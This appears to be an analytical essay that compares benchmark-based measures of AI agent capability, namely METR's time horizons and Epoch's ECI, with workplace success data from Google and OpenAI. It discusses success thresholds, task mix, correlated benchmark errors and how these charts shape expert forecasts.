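Naam uses data from inside Google and OpenAI to argue that the test-based series greatly exaggerate both the level and the growth of what AI can do. At an 80% success rate, AI agents handled real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths he derives from ECI scores are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the length of tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than projections of this kind imply.

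Part of this gap arises because the 6 and 9 hours are projections rather than measurements. They are based on the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points equal one doubling of the horizon. The 4 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview are 27 and 15 times as long as the workplace figures.

METR and OpenAI also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a researcher who knows the project, this alone could shrink the gap from 33 times to about 3. Naam acknowledges this difference but correctly objects that the gap is well over tenfold. Even so, the remaining gap would be fairly small.

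The standard for success is also stricter at work than in METR's suite, where a program checks the result. In a company, an agent may fail because the request was vague or the task was impossible, and such failures matter far more at high success rates. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the β of 0.46 implied by OpenAI's October figures below, impossible tasks at that rate make the 80% horizon almost three times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times shorter. Naam's adjustment, whose size is partly a matter of judgement, is meant to remove this effect.

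The claim about slow growth depends on the success rate too. OpenAI reports that from March to October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of these two ranges gives approximate horizons for each month:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
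| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The workplace horizon grew almost as fast as METR's at a 50% success rate. It barely grew at 80%, which agrees with Naam. The 80% values are less certain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But the pattern makes sense if agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Naam's figure is more relevant for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

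The average success rate also depends on the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's success rates for August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers moved 30% of their requests from communication to infrastructure, the average would fall by about 8 points even if the agents did not change. The mix of requests, unlike a fixed test suite, is likely to shift in this way because people give harder work to agents they have come to trust.

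Naam's figures are consistent with METR's study of Anthropic. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant can save a researcher a lot of time even if it needs correcting every 15 minutes.

The disagreement over the trend is more serious. If the 80% horizon at work doubles only every year and a half, the gap between test results and dependable use is widening quickly. Seven months of data from one company are too little to establish that rate, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

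### How much the agreement is worth

The ECI and METR's time horizon show nearly the same progress in 2024. The ECI rose by 16.5 points, equivalent to 3.3 doublings of the time horizon by the rule of thumb, and the horizon doubled 3.3 times. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule came from comparing the two series. For the same reason, a horizon predicted from a model's ECI score is only that score in other units, so it cannot confirm the score.

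The two series also share sources of error. Both test mostly the same companies' models on work that a computer can check, so both may rise faster than capability in general. They may come to share more sources of error, because Epoch AI developed a programming benchmark, MirrorCode, with METR, and added seven more benchmarks to the ECI in July 2026. A flaw in any benchmark used in both series would affect both.

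A simple formula shows the cost of such overlap. If two measures have equally large errors, σ, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two measures reduces the error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has estimated the correlation for these two series. METR's study of Anthropic also overlaps with them, because AECI is an adaptation of the ECI.

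The same charts influence expert opinion. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's trend and predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts much too conservative, largely because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. She now works at METR and knew how noisy that estimate was. The Anthropic study also led many people to expect faster progress, according to thezvi. If the next surveys give earlier dates, some of the change will come from experts responding to METR's finding, so the surveys will not be fully independent evidence.
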